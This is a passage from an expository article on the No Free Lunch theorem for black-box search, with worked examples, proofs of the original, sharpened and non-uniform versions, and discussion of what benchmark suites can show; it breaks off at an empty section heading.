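# The No Free Lunch theorem for search and what it means for benchmarking search and learning algorithms

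## Black-box search, problems and benchmarks

The No Free Lunch theorem is a result in optimisation theory, the study of how to find the best member of a set of candidates. David Wolpert and William Macready (1995) first published it as a Santa Fe Institute report, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*. It concerns algorithms that repeatedly propose a candidate, receive a score for it, and use the scores so far to pick the next candidate. The theorem is that all such algorithms perform equally well on average, if the average covers every possible way of assigning scores to candidates and weights each equally.

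People who develop search algorithms usually compare them by running them on a fixed set of test problems and publishing the results. If all algorithms are equal on average, it is unclear what such results show. Strauss and Balasubramanian argue in *No Free Lunch*, an introduction to the theorem's journal version, that an algorithm that wins on a chosen set of tests must lose, on average, over all the problems outside the set. They conclude that anyone who claims a better algorithm on the strength of tests is "actually proving it's worse". The inference is sound for that one average, but most of the debate about the theorem is over whether that average matters for the problems people want to solve. The debate is hard to follow without exact definitions of a problem, an algorithm and a score.

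### A small search problem

Suppose a baker wants to know which oven temperature makes the best loaf. The oven has four settings, 180, 200, 220 and 240 °C, and the baker's family scores each loaf 1, 2 or 3, where 3 is the best. The four settings form the search space X, and the three scores form the value set Y. An objective function f assigns each point in X a value in Y. Suppose that here f(180) = 1, f(200) = 2, f(220) = 3 and f(240) = 1.

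Each objective function is a separate problem. A different flour might have a different objective function, and with four settings and three scores there are 3^4 = 81 possible functions. In general there are |Y|^|X|, where |X| is the number of points and |Y| is the number of values. This count grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no choices make 1,024 points, and even with only two possible scores there are 2^1024 objective functions on those points, a number with 309 digits.

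In the journal version, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) require X and Y to be finite. They point out that this is a minor restriction in practice, because a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Even for a continuous temperature dial, a program can represent only finitely many settings.

In black-box search, the only information about the objective function is its values at the points already evaluated. The baker does not know f, and each evaluation is a loaf. Culberson, in *On the Futility of Blind Search*, illustrates this with a scene from the film *UHF*. A blind man on a park bench gives a Rubik's cube a random twist, holds it up to his friend and asks "Is this it?" The friend says no, and they start again. The baker learns a little more from a score of 2 than the blind man does from a plain no.

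After m bakes, the baker's notebook holds m pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₘ, yₘ), each a setting and its score. A deterministic search algorithm is a function that takes any such record, including the empty one, and returns a point of X not yet in it. The trace is the sequence of scores in the order they were recorded, (y₁, …, yₘ).

In hill climbing, the baker starts at 200, tries the settings on either side, moves to the better one if it is an improvement, and repeats the process from there. The loaf at 200 scores 2. The neighbours, 180 and 220, score 1 and 3, so the baker moves to 220, whose one untried neighbour, 240, scores 1. The trace is (2, 1, 3, 1). It includes the loaf at 180 even though the baker never moved there. Wolpert and Macready are careful to count such loaves, because counting only the moves would understate how many settings hill climbing has to try.

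A performance measure is a number computed from the trace alone. One common kind fixes a budget of m evaluations and takes the best value found, which for the hill climber after two bakes is 2. Another fixes a target and counts the evaluations until the search reaches it, which for a target score of 3 was three bakes. In their survey *Benchmarking in Optimization*, Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020) see merits in both. A fixed budget always gives a well-defined result. A fixed target allows statements such as "ten times faster", which mean more to most readers than a solution better by 0.2%, but it requires a decision about how to treat runs that never reach the target.

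Random search evaluates unvisited points in random order. It makes no use of the scores, which is why it serves as the baseline. In the kitchen above, the 220 setting is equally likely to come up first, second, third or fourth, so random search needs 2.5 bakes on average to find it, and hill climbing from 200 does slightly worse. (With a flour whose best setting is 200, hill climbing would win at the first loaf.)

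More generally, suppose that K of the N points in X fall short of some target. The chance that random search misses the target in m distinct evaluations is

K/N × (K − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (K − m + 1)/(N − m + 1).

For a large space this is close to (K/N)^m. With 300 evaluations, random search has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the best 1% of points, however large the space. Wolpert and Macready derived an equivalent formula and proposed it as a yardstick, by which an algorithm that does no better than random search on a function has not worked well on that function.

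The last part of the setup is the problem distribution P(f), the probability of meeting each objective function. Wolpert and Macready give two reasons for using a probability even when, as with the baker's one bag of flour, there is only one function. First, even someone who can write the function down in full does not know where its best point lies, or there would be no need to search. Second, someone who uses the same algorithm on a whole class of problems already treats the differences within the class as unknown, or at least as unusable. The original theorem takes P(f) to be uniform, so each function in the baker's example has a probability of 1/81.

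### Counting distinct evaluations

Many working algorithms keep no full record of the points they have evaluated, and they return to some of them. In the baker's problem, a second loaf at 200 °C would score 2 again, which the baker could have read from the notebook. How often an algorithm repeats itself depends on both the algorithm and the function, in a way too complicated to correct for afterwards, so Wolpert and Macready count only distinct evaluations. In their 1995 report, they skip an algorithm's repeats and treat what remains, the "compacted" version, as the algorithm. This works as long as the original never gets stuck for good among points it has already tried. They add that the resources a search uses usually depend mainly on the distinct evaluations.

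Radcliffe and Surry (1995), in *Fundamental Limitations on Search Algorithms*, considered this too hasty. They argued that most practical algorithms do revisit points, because checking each new candidate against everything tried before takes longer as the history grows. Memory is seldom the obstacle, since computers can store long histories. Reducing repeats can therefore sometimes improve such an algorithm without any knowledge of the problem. The equality in the theorem holds between non-revisiting algorithms, a narrower class than the programs people run.

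Running time does not affect the score either, because a trace contains no timings. Two bakers with the same trace get the same score even if one spends a week thinking between loaves. This is a sensible simplification when each evaluation is a physical experiment or a long simulation, because the evaluations take up nearly all of the time. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), which describes a widely used platform for testing optimisers, gives another reason to count evaluations: the count does not depend on the computer, programming language or compiler, so researchers can compare results gathered years apart. But counting only evaluations can mislead. As Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues note, one algorithm may do far more computing per evaluation than another, which matters to someone who needs an answer by the next morning. They recommend reporting both the number of evaluations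 and the running time.

### Algorithms inside and outside the definition

The definition covers a wide range of methods, including simulated annealing and evolutionary algorithms. Simulated annealing, which is modelled on statistical physics, proposes a random neighbour of the current point. It always moves there if the neighbour is better and sometimes moves there if it is worse, but less often as the search goes on. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of points, tends to select those with high scores, and makes new points by randomly changing the selected points or combining parts of two of them. Both methods get information about f only by evaluating points, and both derive the next point from the record so far.

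The theorem covers search algorithms that use randomness. A computer's random numbers normally come from a deterministic generator that starts from a number called the seed, and Radcliffe and Surry add the seed to the algorithm's inputs. Wolpert and Macready also extend their proof to algorithms that choose the next unvisited point truly at random.

Branch and bound, a standard method for scheduling and routing, falls outside black-box search. It builds a solution piece by piece and abandons a partial solution as soon as a bound shows that no way of completing it can beat the best solution found so far. In planning a delivery round, for instance, it can discard every route whose first leg is already longer than some complete route it has found. To do this, it must know how the legs make up a route's total length, but a black box returns only the total.

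### What people use benchmark suites for

A benchmark suite is a fixed collection of test problems, with rules for running and scoring algorithms on them. For the baker, it might be six of the 81 possible flours. The best-known suite on the COCO platform, called BBOB, has 24 functions. Their formulas are public, but the algorithms under test have to treat them as black boxes. Each function comes in many instances, such as shifted or rotated copies, so that no algorithm can benefit from the best point always being in the same place.

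Hansen and colleagues describe a typical suite as having 20 to 100 functions, 5 to 15 instances of each, and up to about 100 targets per instance. Testing a single algorithm can therefore produce between 100 and 150,000 evaluation counts, which are too many to read without a summary. They state that their summary assumes a uniform distribution over the "problems of interest", meaning the problems that users want solved. In practice, this means that a user meets each problem with similar probability and has no simple way to tell which one it is. A benchmark average and the theorem therefore both use uniform weights, but the benchmark applies them to a few dozen selected functions, while the theorem applies them to all |Y|^|X| possible functions.

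According to a survey by Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues, most benchmark studies compare two or more algorithms, sometimes as a competition. The resulting ranking holds for the functions in the suite, whatever the algorithms' average performance over other functions. Developers also use suites to tune an algorithm's parameters, looking for the combination that scores best. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, has a population size, a mutation rate and often dozens of other parameters. According to the same survey, probably the most classical hope is prediction, meaning that results on the suite will carry over to untested problems and so help users choose an algorithm. Prediction requires the results to support a claim about functions outside the suite, and Strauss and Balasubramanian's complaint begins to apply here.

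Some suites were never meant to support that claim. *Benchmarking that Matters* (Kononova, van Stein and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by 17 benchmarking researchers, explains that the designers of BBOB chose functions to isolate particular difficulties. The suite includes a sphere, which is about the easiest function there is, mainly for comparison with an ellipsoid, which is the same bowl stretched hard in some directions. The gap between an algorithm's results on the two functions shows how much the stretching worsens its performance. Academics want this kind of explanation, while an engineer in industry typically wants a reliable choice of algorithm for one expensive problem, often with little information about it and a tight limit on evaluations. Kononova and colleagues consider the present suites much better suited to the first purpose, and cite the No Free Lunch theorems as the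 reason a performance figure means nothing unless one knows which problems it refers to.

### The hope for an all-purpose optimiser

Some researchers hoped for a single best method, and others doubted there was one, before the theorem appeared. Hans-Paul Schwefel, one of the founders of evolutionary computation, observed in his 1975 doctoral thesis that an optimal method would make all the others superfluous, yet the number of methods kept growing. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues report that by the 1980s some researchers claimed one algorithm could outperform all others on average, and cite David Goldberg's 1989 book on genetic algorithms, a branch of evolutionary computation. Culberson remembers the early conferences in that field as full of papers purporting to show that one way of recombining two points was better than another, often based on selected experiments on test suites, though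 he concedes that few of their authors would have defended the claims in full generality if pressed.

In their 1995 report, Wolpert and Macready complain that people apply such algorithms, with little or no modification, to any function in a wide class, and they call this attitude "blind faith". The name of the theorem comes from the same passage. A free lunch would be effective search without any knowledge of the function, and they hold that an algorithm performs only as well as the knowledge that somebody has put into it. Their 1997 paper appeared in the first issue of *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation*, so it reached the researchers whose methods it concerned. In it they add that the name also marks a parallel with earlier results on learning from data.

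The 1995 version of the theorem concerns the histogram of values that an algorithm has found after m distinct evaluations, such as how many loaves scored 1, how many 2 and how many 3. The 1997 version concerns the whole trace, which keeps the values in order, so it also covers measures that depend on when a good value turned up, such as the number of bakes before the first loaf that scores 3.

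## The averaging theorem and why it holds

In Theorem 1 of their 1997 paper, Wolpert and Macready compare two algorithms by running both on every objective function and adding up the results. Let a and b be any two non-revisiting algorithms, let m be a number of evaluations no larger than |X|, and let t be any trace of length m. Write P(t | f, m, a) for the probability that algorithm a produces the trace t in m evaluations of f. The theorem is that

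Σ_f P(t | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(t | f, m, b),

where the sum runs over all |Y|^|X| objective functions.

A deterministic algorithm produces exactly one trace of length m on each function, so each probability is 0 or 1 and each side of the equation is a count of functions. In the baker example, the trace (2, 3) means that the first loaf scores 2 and the second scores 3. A baker who tries 200 °C and then 180 °C gets this trace on nine of the 81 functions. A baker who works from the coldest setting to the hottest also gets it on nine, but these are different functions, because the first baker needs a score of 2 at 200 °C and the second needs a score of 3 there.

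If all functions are equally likely, every algorithm has the same chance of producing any given trace. This is stronger than the usual summary of the theorem, that all algorithms perform equally well on average. A performance measure depends only on the trace, so every algorithm also has the same chance of getting any given score. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state the theorem in terms of scores. For any two algorithms a and b, any performance measure and any score k, a scores k on exactly as many functions as b does. The two algorithms therefore have the same average, median, spread and worst score over all functions.

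### Eight functions on three points

The smallest interesting case has three points, X = {1, 2, 3}, and two values, Y = {0, 1}, so there are 2^3 = 8 functions from X to Y. The table lists each function by its values at points 1, 2 and 3, in that order, so 001 is the function whose only 1 is at point 3. The goal is to find a point where the function's value is 1.

One algorithm always evaluates points 1, 2 and 3 in that order. The other is adaptive and starts at point 2. If the value there is 0, it evaluates point 3 and then point 1, and if the value is 1, it evaluates point 1 and then point 3.

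| Function | Trace, fixed order | Evaluations to find a 1 | Trace, adaptive rule | Evaluations to find a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | – | 000 | – |
| 001 | 001 | 3 | 010 | 2 |
| 010 | 010 | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| 011 | 011 | 2 | 101 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 001 | 3 |
| 101 | 101 | 1 | 011 | 2 |
| 110 | 110 | 1 | 110 | 1 |
| 111 | 111 | 1 | 111 | 1 |

Each of the eight possible traces appears exactly once in each trace column. Over the seven functions that contain a 1, each algorithm needs 11 evaluations in total, an average of 11/7, or about 1.57.

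The two algorithms differ widely on smaller groups of functions. On 001, 010 and 011, the adaptive rule needs 4 evaluations in total and the fixed order needs 7. On the other four functions, the adaptive rule needs 7 and the fixed order needs 4. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the general rule that, for any set of functions, an algorithm's total score inside the set equals a constant minus its total outside the set. The constant is the same for all algorithms, and here it is 11.

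The adaptive rule wins on three functions and loses on only two, 100 and 101. Its extra win is not a free lunch, because it loses by two evaluations on 100 and never wins by more than one. Wolpert specifies that an algorithm "loses on as many" functions as it wins only if each win and loss is weighted by its size. A plain count of wins can favour one algorithm.

This problem has twelve deterministic algorithms, because there are three choices for the first point and then two choices for the next point for each of the two values the first might have. Six of the algorithms use a fixed order and six let the first value determine the second point, but all twelve average 11/7.

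Grzegorz Sroka carried out a larger enumeration in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026), running 24 algorithms on all 16 functions from four points to {0, 1} to search for a 0. The results agreed with the theorem, which implies that every algorithm needs 26/15 evaluations on average over the fifteen functions that contain a 0. But the 24 algorithms were the 24 fixed orders in which the points can be visited. The enumeration left out the other 552 of the 4 × 3² × 2⁴ = 576 possible deterministic algorithms, which react to the values they find. People rarely doubt that two fixed orders tie on average. The surprising part of the theorem is that reacting to the values does not help either, and showing this requires the proof.

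### Matching functions to traces

Let N be the number of points in X. Any deterministic, non-revisiting algorithm that runs until it has evaluated all N points produces a full trace of N values on each function. There are |Y|^N functions and |Y|^N possible full traces, so if no two functions share a full trace, each full trace comes from exactly one function.

No two functions produce the same trace, because anyone who knows the algorithm can work out the function from its trace. The algorithm always starts at the same point x₁, so the first value in the trace is f(x₁). That point and its value determine the second point x₂, so the second value is f(x₂). Continuing in this way gives the value of f at every point. Suppose the adaptive rule has produced the trace 101. It starts at point 2, so f(2) = 1. After a 1 it goes to point 1, so f(1) = 0, and the remaining value is f(3) = 1. The function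 is therefore 011, as in the table.

A shorter trace t, of length m, is the beginning of |Y|^(N − m) full traces, one for each way of filling in the remaining N − m values. Each of these comes from one function, so

Σ_f P(t | f, m, a) = |Y|^(N − m).

The algorithm a does not appear on the right-hand side, which proves the theorem for deterministic algorithms. In the baker's kitchen the formula gives 3^(4 − 2) = 9 functions for the trace (2, 3), as above. Dividing by the total number of functions gives each trace of length m a probability of 1/|Y|^m, so all traces of a given length are equally likely.

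We can draw the algorithm as a tree, as Sroka does for four points. The root is the first point to evaluate, with one branch for each possible value there. Each branch leads to the next point, until the path reaches a leaf, which stands for a full trace. A function's values determine which branches to follow, so each function leads to one leaf. Putting different points at the nodes gives a different algorithm and sends the functions to different leaves, but each leaf still receives exactly one function.

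The proof depends on the algorithm never repeating a point. An algorithm that began by evaluating point 2 twice could never produce a trace starting 0, 1, and it would produce traces starting 0, 0 twice as often as an algorithm that never repeats a point.

Wolpert and Macready prove the theorem differently, by induction on m. For m = 1, |Y|^(N − 1) functions have a given value at the algorithm's first point, whichever point that is. Each further evaluation divides this count by |Y|, because every value is equally common at the next point among the functions that match the values seen so far. They explain that summing over all functions ensures that an algorithm's past performance has no bearing on its future performance.

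The theorem also shortens calculations. Suppose we want to know on what fraction of functions a particular evolutionary algorithm would find a particular mix of values in its first m evaluations. Tracing the algorithm on every function would be infeasible. But the answer is the same for all algorithms, so we can work it out for the simplest one, which visits the points in a fixed order. For three of the baker's loaves there are 27 equally likely traces, and six of them contain a 1, a 2 and a 3. Any baking strategy therefore gets one loaf of each score on 6/27 = 2/9 of the functions.

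### Drawing each value on demand

Culberson reaches the same result with almost no counting, using an adversary argument. An imaginary adversary inside the black box has not chosen a function when the search begins. Each time the algorithm submits a new point, the adversary draws a value from Y uniformly at random and records it, so that the same point always gets the same value. However the algorithm chooses its points, the values it gets back are random draws, so every algorithm has the same distribution of traces.

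The adversary's procedure is equivalent to choosing f uniformly at the outset. Once the algorithm has visited every point, the adversary has a table of N independent draws, and each possible table has probability 1/|Y|^N. English (1996), in *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers*, points out that a distribution over functions is uniform if and only if the values at different points are independent and each value is equally likely. English compares the points to identical roulette wheels. A gambler can use all the earlier spins to choose the next wheel, but the odds on the next spin stay the same.

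In the baker's kitchen, suppose that the loaves at 180, 200 and 220 °C have scored 1, 2 and 3. Three of the 81 functions fit this record, and they give 240 °C a score of 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Under the uniform distribution, then, the baker knows no more about 240 °C than before the first loaf. A real baker would surely expect something from the upward trend. That expectation rests on a belief that similar temperatures make similar loaves, and the uniform distribution contains no such belief. (Whether it is a reasonable distribution for real problems is a separate matter.)

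The theorem needs only that each new value be independent of the record so far and of the choice of point that the record led to. In a preface added later to the 1996 paper, English makes a stronger claim, that the points an algorithm selects are statistically independent of the values it finds there. This is false for an adaptive algorithm. In the three-point example, the adaptive rule's second point is always 3 when its first value is 0, so that value determines where it looks next.

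### Algorithms that use chance

A randomised algorithm can produce different traces on the same function, so the one-to-one match between functions and traces does not apply to it directly. Wolpert and Macready extend their induction to this case by describing the algorithm as a rule that gives, for each record, the probability of choosing each unvisited point next. Every step of the induction still holds.

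There is also a shortcut, since, as McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, remarks, the randomised case reduces immediately to the deterministic one. Suppose that the algorithm tosses all its coins before the search begins and stores the results in a list r. Once r is fixed, what remains is a deterministic algorithm, a_r, and the count from the proof applies to it. Averaging over the possible lists gives

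Σ_f P(t | f, m, a) = Σ_r P(r) Σ_f P(t | f, m, a_r) = Σ_r P(r) |Y|^(N − m) = |Y|^(N − m),

because the probabilities P(r) add up to 1. The coins must have nothing to do with f, which is true of any ordinary random number generator.

Random search is one of these algorithms, so every algorithm has the same average performance as random search. In the three-point example, random search needs an average of 2 evaluations on each of the three functions with a single 1, 4/3 on each of the three functions with two 1s, and 1 on the function 111. The total is 6 + 4 + 1 = 11, the same as for the fixed order and the adaptive rule.

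### Hill climbing and hill descending

Wolpert and Macready illustrate the theorem by comparing hill climbing with hill descending, which moves to the worst neighbour at each step. Averaged over all functions, the two perform equally well at finding a maximum, and no better or worse than random search, although most people would expect hill climbing to beat hill descending.

Suppose the baker buys an oven with a hundred settings, and the scores are still 1, 2 and 3. Averaged over all 3^100 functions, the chance that ten different settings include no 3 is (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%. The hill climber and the hill descender therefore each have about a 98% chance of finding a top-scoring loaf within ten attempts. Exploring around good loaves doesn't help the climber, because under the uniform distribution the settings next to a good loaf are no more likely to score well than any others.

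This example also shows that a search no better than random can still be fast. English calculates that, on the uniform average, an algorithm has a 99.99% chance of finding a value better than 99.999% of the possible values in fewer than a million evaluations. When the values have no pattern, the order in which an algorithm evaluates points makes good values neither easier nor harder to find.

McDermott gives an informal explanation of the tie. Some functions have structure that helps an algorithm, as when high values lead a hill climber to higher ones. Others have just as much structure, but it misleads the algorithm. Both kinds are very rare compared with functions that have almost no structure, on which every algorithm does about as well as random search. If that is right, a hill climber and a hill descender score about the same on most functions, and their differences on the rest cancel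 out.

None of this is a reason to prefer descending. Wolpert concludes only that a preference for either direction has no formal justification without an argument that P(f) favours the functions on which that direction works. The baker has such an argument if similar temperatures make similar loaves.

### The time to reach a best point

Since all algorithms take the same time on average, one can ask how long that is. Suppose that n of the N points are optimal. Igel and Toussaint give the average number of evaluations that any non-revisiting algorithm needs to reach one of them:

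(N + 1)/(n + 1).

The average here covers only the functions with exactly n optimal points. The tie holds on some subsets of functions and fails on others. It holds on this one because a full trace lists the function's value at each point exactly once, in some order. The functions with n optimal points therefore match one-to-one with the full traces that contain n optimal values, and in those traces the optimal values are equally likely to occupy any n of the N positions.

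The formula follows by symmetry. The n optimal values divide the other N − n values into n + 1 runs, one before the first optimal value, one after the last, and one in each gap between them (some runs may be empty). The runs all have the same average length, which is therefore (N − n)/(n + 1). The search evaluates every value in the first run and then the first optimal value, so on average it needs (N − n)/(n + 1) + 1 = (N + 1)/(n + 1) evaluations.

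With four oven settings and a single best one, this is 5/2, the 2.5 bakes random search needed. With thirty yes-or-no choices and a single best combination, it is about 537 million evaluations. Culberson expresses the same difficulty as the fraction of functions on which an algorithm finds the best point within k evaluations, which is k/N when all values differ. For thirty choices and a million evaluations, that is about one function in a thousand, and the fraction halves with each added choice.

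When there are many optimal points, the average number of evaluations needed to find one depends almost entirely on the fraction of the space they make up. Finding one of ten optimal points among 1,000 takes 1,001/11 = 91 evaluations on average. Igel and Toussaint used the formula to study encodings in which several points represent the same solution, as is common in evolutionary algorithms. If every solution in this example has two encodings, there are 20 optimal points among 2,000, and the average rises only to 2,001/21, or about 95.

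Pure random search is impractical for a large space, but Culberson describes a simpler method with the same average time, which starts at a random point and goes through the space in a fixed cycle. If there is a single best point, the cycle is equally likely to reach it at any step from 1 to N, so it takes (N + 1)/2 evaluations on average. This holds even for one particular function, because the average is over the random starting points. If there are several best points, the two methods can have different average times, because the cycle may have a long way to go when those points are bunched together.

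### Performance as an inner product

The tie depends on giving every function the same weight. Wolpert and Macready also derive a formula for an arbitrary problem distribution P(f), and Wolpert regards it as the more fundamental result. The derivation takes two steps. First, the chance of a trace t is its chance on each function, weighted by the probability of meeting that function:

P(t | m, a) = Σ_f P(f) P(t | f, m, a).

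This step assumes that the choice of algorithm does not change which functions turn up. Next, let Φ be a performance measure. Multiplying the score of each trace by the trace's probability and adding over all traces gives the expected performance:

E(Φ | m, a) = Σ_f P(f) E(Φ | f, m, a).

The right-hand side is an inner product of two lists of numbers, each with one entry per function. It multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products. One list is P(f), which gives how often each function occurs and is the same for every algorithm. The other is the algorithm's expected score on each function, which does not depend on P(f).

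In the three-point example, the weights on the functions determine which algorithm needs fewer evaluations on average. For the seven functions from 001 to 111, the evaluations needed to find a 1 are (3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1) for the fixed order and (2, 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 1) for the adaptive rule. With a weight of 1/7 on each function, both algorithms average 11/7. If 010 comes up half of the time and each of the other six functions one time in twelve, the fixed order averages 1.75 evaluations and the adaptive rule 1.33. If 100 comes up half of the time instead, the fixed order averages 1.33 and the adaptive rule 2.17.

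The formula can also be read geometrically, in a space with one axis for each function, eight in this case. For a given trace, such as a 0 followed by a 1, each deterministic algorithm corresponds to a vector whose coordinate is 1 for every function on which the algorithm produces that trace and 0 for the others. The fixed order's vector has 1s at 010 and 011, and the adaptive rule's has 1s at 001 and 101.

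By Theorem 1, every algorithm's arrow has the same number of 1s, here two, so all the arrows have the same length and make the same angle with the diagonal, which is the direction of the uniform distribution. They therefore lie on a cone around the diagonal, at an angle of 60° in this example. The problem distribution P(f) is another arrow in the same space, and the chance that an algorithm produces the chosen trace is the inner product of its arrow with P(f). If P(f) points along the diagonal, every algorithm's arrow is equally close to it and no algorithm has an advantage. If P(f) points elsewhere, the algorithms whose arrows make smaller angles with it produce the trace more often. Wolpert and Macready call these algorithms "aligned" with P(f), and they are the ones to use when the trace is a good one.

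Wolpert and Macready use alignment to explain why search works so well in some fields. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They argue that years of research have produced algorithms aligned with the distribution of cases that researchers care about, even though nobody has written that distribution down. The explanation is plausible, but the lack of an explicit distribution makes it hard to test. Wolpert and Macready concede that even finding a plausible P(f) is often difficult, and that deriving the best algorithm from a known P(f) often appears difficult too. They note, however, that for some families of problems, a type of statistical model called a Markov random field gives P(f) explicitly.

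## Closure under permutation, the exact condition for equality

All algorithms tie under the uniform distribution and under many others. Suppose the baker knows exactly how the flour behaves: one temperature gives a loaf that scores 3, one gives a 2 and two give a 1. However, an electrician has wired the oven's dial at random, so the baker doesn't know which label goes with which temperature. The 24 possible wirings are equally likely, and they produce 12 different objective functions, because swapping the two temperatures that score 1 changes nothing. The baker's knowledge has narrowed the 81 possible functions to 12. Even so, every strategy needs 2.5 bakes on average to find the best loaf, because the scores seen so far don't help the baker choose among the untried labels.

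In 1995, Radcliffe and Surry held the objective function fixed and varied the coding, which is the rule that matches the labels an algorithm works with to the solutions. They proved that all non-revisiting algorithms perform equally over any set of codings that contains every relabelling of its members. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley then gave the exact condition for equal performance in *The No Free Lunch and Description Length* (2001). Rowe, Vose and Wright describe Schumacher's approach as an extension of Radcliffe and Surry's in *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch* (2009).

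### The sharpened theorem

A permutation π of X is a one-to-one reassignment of the points of X. Combining it with an objective function f gives the function f∘π, whose value at x is f(π(x)). This function has the same values as f, rearranged among the points. A set F of functions is closed under permutation if it contains f∘π for every f in F and every π. The baker's 12 functions form a closed set, and removing any one of them leaves a set that is not closed.

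The 2001 result, usually known as the sharpened No Free Lunch theorem, concerns a set F whose functions all have the same probability. All non-revisiting algorithms tie on F, on every performance measure, if and only if F is closed under permutation. In the notation of Theorem 1,

Σ_{f∈F} P(t | f, m, a) = Σ_{f∈F} P(t | f, m, b)

for all algorithms a and b, all m and all traces t, exactly when F is closed. The set of all |Y|^|X| functions is closed, so the original theorem is a special case.

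In the travelling salesman problem, a point of X is a complete round trip, so closure under permutation requires every way of reassigning the lengths to the trips. Relabelling the cities gives only some of these. Five cities have 12 different round trips, and if their lengths all differ, there are 12! = 479,001,600 ways to reassign them, but only 120 ways to relabel the cities. McDermott found that a paper by Woodward and Neil had permuted the cities instead of the lengths when it argued that the theorem applies to the travelling salesman problem.

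### Base classes

Permuting the points of the search space rearranges a function's values without changing how often each one occurs. Two functions belong to the same base class if each value occurs equally often in both. Any member f of a base class can be permuted into any other member g by pairing the points where f takes each value with the points where g takes it. A closed set that contains one member of a base class therefore contains all of them, so the closed sets are exactly the base classes and their unions.

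Igel and Toussaint illustrate this with the sixteen functions from four points to {0, 1}, which fall into five base classes according to how many 1s they have.

| Number of 1s | Functions | Size of the class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | 1 |
| 1 | 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000 | 4 |
| 2 | 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100 | 6 |
| 3 | 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110 | 4 |
| 4 | 1111 | 1 |

The four functions with a single 1 form a closed set, and the set stays closed if we add 0000. If we add 0011, the set is no longer closed unless we also add the other five functions with two 1s.

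Functions with a single 1 are known as needles in a haystack. Whitley and Watson, in *Complexity Theory and the No Free Lunch Theorem*, credit English with pointing out that all algorithms tie on them. A familiar case is guessing a four-digit PIN, which has 10,000 objective functions, one for each PIN. If they are equally likely, every method of guessing needs 5,000.5 attempts on average. Each function has a very short description, its PIN, so the functions in a closed set can have a pattern.

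### Why closure is sufficient and necessary

On a single base class, every full trace is an arrangement of the same list of values, and there are as many arrangements as functions in the class. As shown in the proof of the original theorem, no two functions give an algorithm the same full trace, so each arrangement occurs exactly once, whichever algorithm we run. In the earlier example with three points, the fixed order's traces on 001, 010 and 100 are 001, 010 and 100. The adaptive rule's traces are 010, 100 and 001, the same three in a different order, so both algorithms need six evaluations in total on this class. Since all algorithms tie on each base class, they also tie on any union of base classes.

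Conversely, if F contains a function but lacks one of its rearrangements, then two algorithms can differ in total performance over F. The set {001, 010, 011}, on which the adaptive rule beat the fixed order by 4 evaluations to 7, contains 001 but lacks 100. Visiting the points in the order 1, 2, 3 gives the trace 001 on the function 001. Visiting them in the order 3, 2, 1 gives that trace only on the missing function 100. If a performance measure awards 1 to the trace 001 and 0 to every other trace, the first order scores 1 in total over the set and the second scores 0. Rowe and colleagues prove the general case in the same way, by choosing a second algorithm that could match the first one's traces only if the set contained the missing function.

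### Functions with unequal probabilities

The sharpened theorem still gives every function in F the same weight. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, extended it to arbitrary distributions over problems. All algorithms tie on every performance measure if and only if P(f) = P(g) whenever f and g belong to the same base class. Such a distribution is called block-uniform, and its probabilities may differ between classes. With the sixteen functions above, we could give 1111 probability 1/2, each function with a single 1 probability 1/8, and the rest 0, and all algorithms would still tie.

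People often describe the condition more narrowly. Sroka, for instance, writes that the theorem guarantees equality only under uniform sampling from a closed set. Marshall and Hinton (2009), in *Beyond No Free Lunch*, require a closed set and a uniform or block-uniform distribution over it. The requirements on the set and the distribution are one requirement, since leaving a function out of the set is the same as giving it zero probability.

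To prove that a block-uniform distribution is sufficient, Igel and Toussaint sort the functions by base class. Let B_h be the class with histogram h, meaning the list of how often each value occurs, and let p_h be the probability of each function in it. The chance that algorithm a produces the trace t is then

Σ_f P(f) P(t | f, m, a) = Σ_h p_h Σ_{f∈B_h} P(t | f, m, a).

Each inner sum runs over one base class, where all algorithms tie, so it does not depend on a. Neither does the total.

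To prove the other direction, suppose that two functions in the same base class have different probabilities. Then two algorithms that each visit the points in a fixed order can have different chances of producing the same trace. For example, let f have the scores 1, 2, 3, 1 at 180, 200, 220 and 240 °C and a probability of 10%, and let g have the scores 1, 3, 2, 1 at the same temperatures and a probability of 2%. One baker tries the temperatures in increasing order and gets the trace (1, 2, 3, 1) only on f. Another tries 180, 220, 200 and 240 °C and gets the same trace only on g. The first baker therefore has a 10% chance of this trace and the second a 2% chance. In general, if g = f∘π and the first algorithm visits the points in the order ξ₁, …, ξ_N, the second visits them in the order π⁻¹(ξ₁), …, π⁻¹(ξ_N). Since g(π⁻¹(ξᵢ)) = f(ξᵢ), the second algorithm gets the same trace on g as the first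 gets on f.

As in the proof of the sharpened theorem, the performance measure here is artificial. It rewards one complete trace, including the evaluations made after the best point has been found. So when P(f) is not block-uniform, we know only that some pair of algorithms differs on some measure. Igel and Toussaint say this is not a free lunch but ensures the possibility of a "free appetizer".

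Algorithms can tie on simpler measures even when the set of functions is not closed under permutation. Take three points and the three functions with values (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2), all equally likely. These are half of a base class of six, so the set is not closed. Each point has each value once, so all algorithms tie if they get only one evaluation. With two evaluations their results can differ, because an algorithm that finds a 1 at the first point can go straight to the third, where the 3 must be, while another might evaluate the second.

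Several people, including English and Matthew Streeter, arrived at the non-uniform theorem independently. According to Rowe and colleagues, one half of it follows from Radcliffe and Surry's 1995 work, although Radcliffe and Surry seem not to have noticed, and the other half is in Schumacher's 2000 doctoral thesis.

### What the baker can learn under a tie

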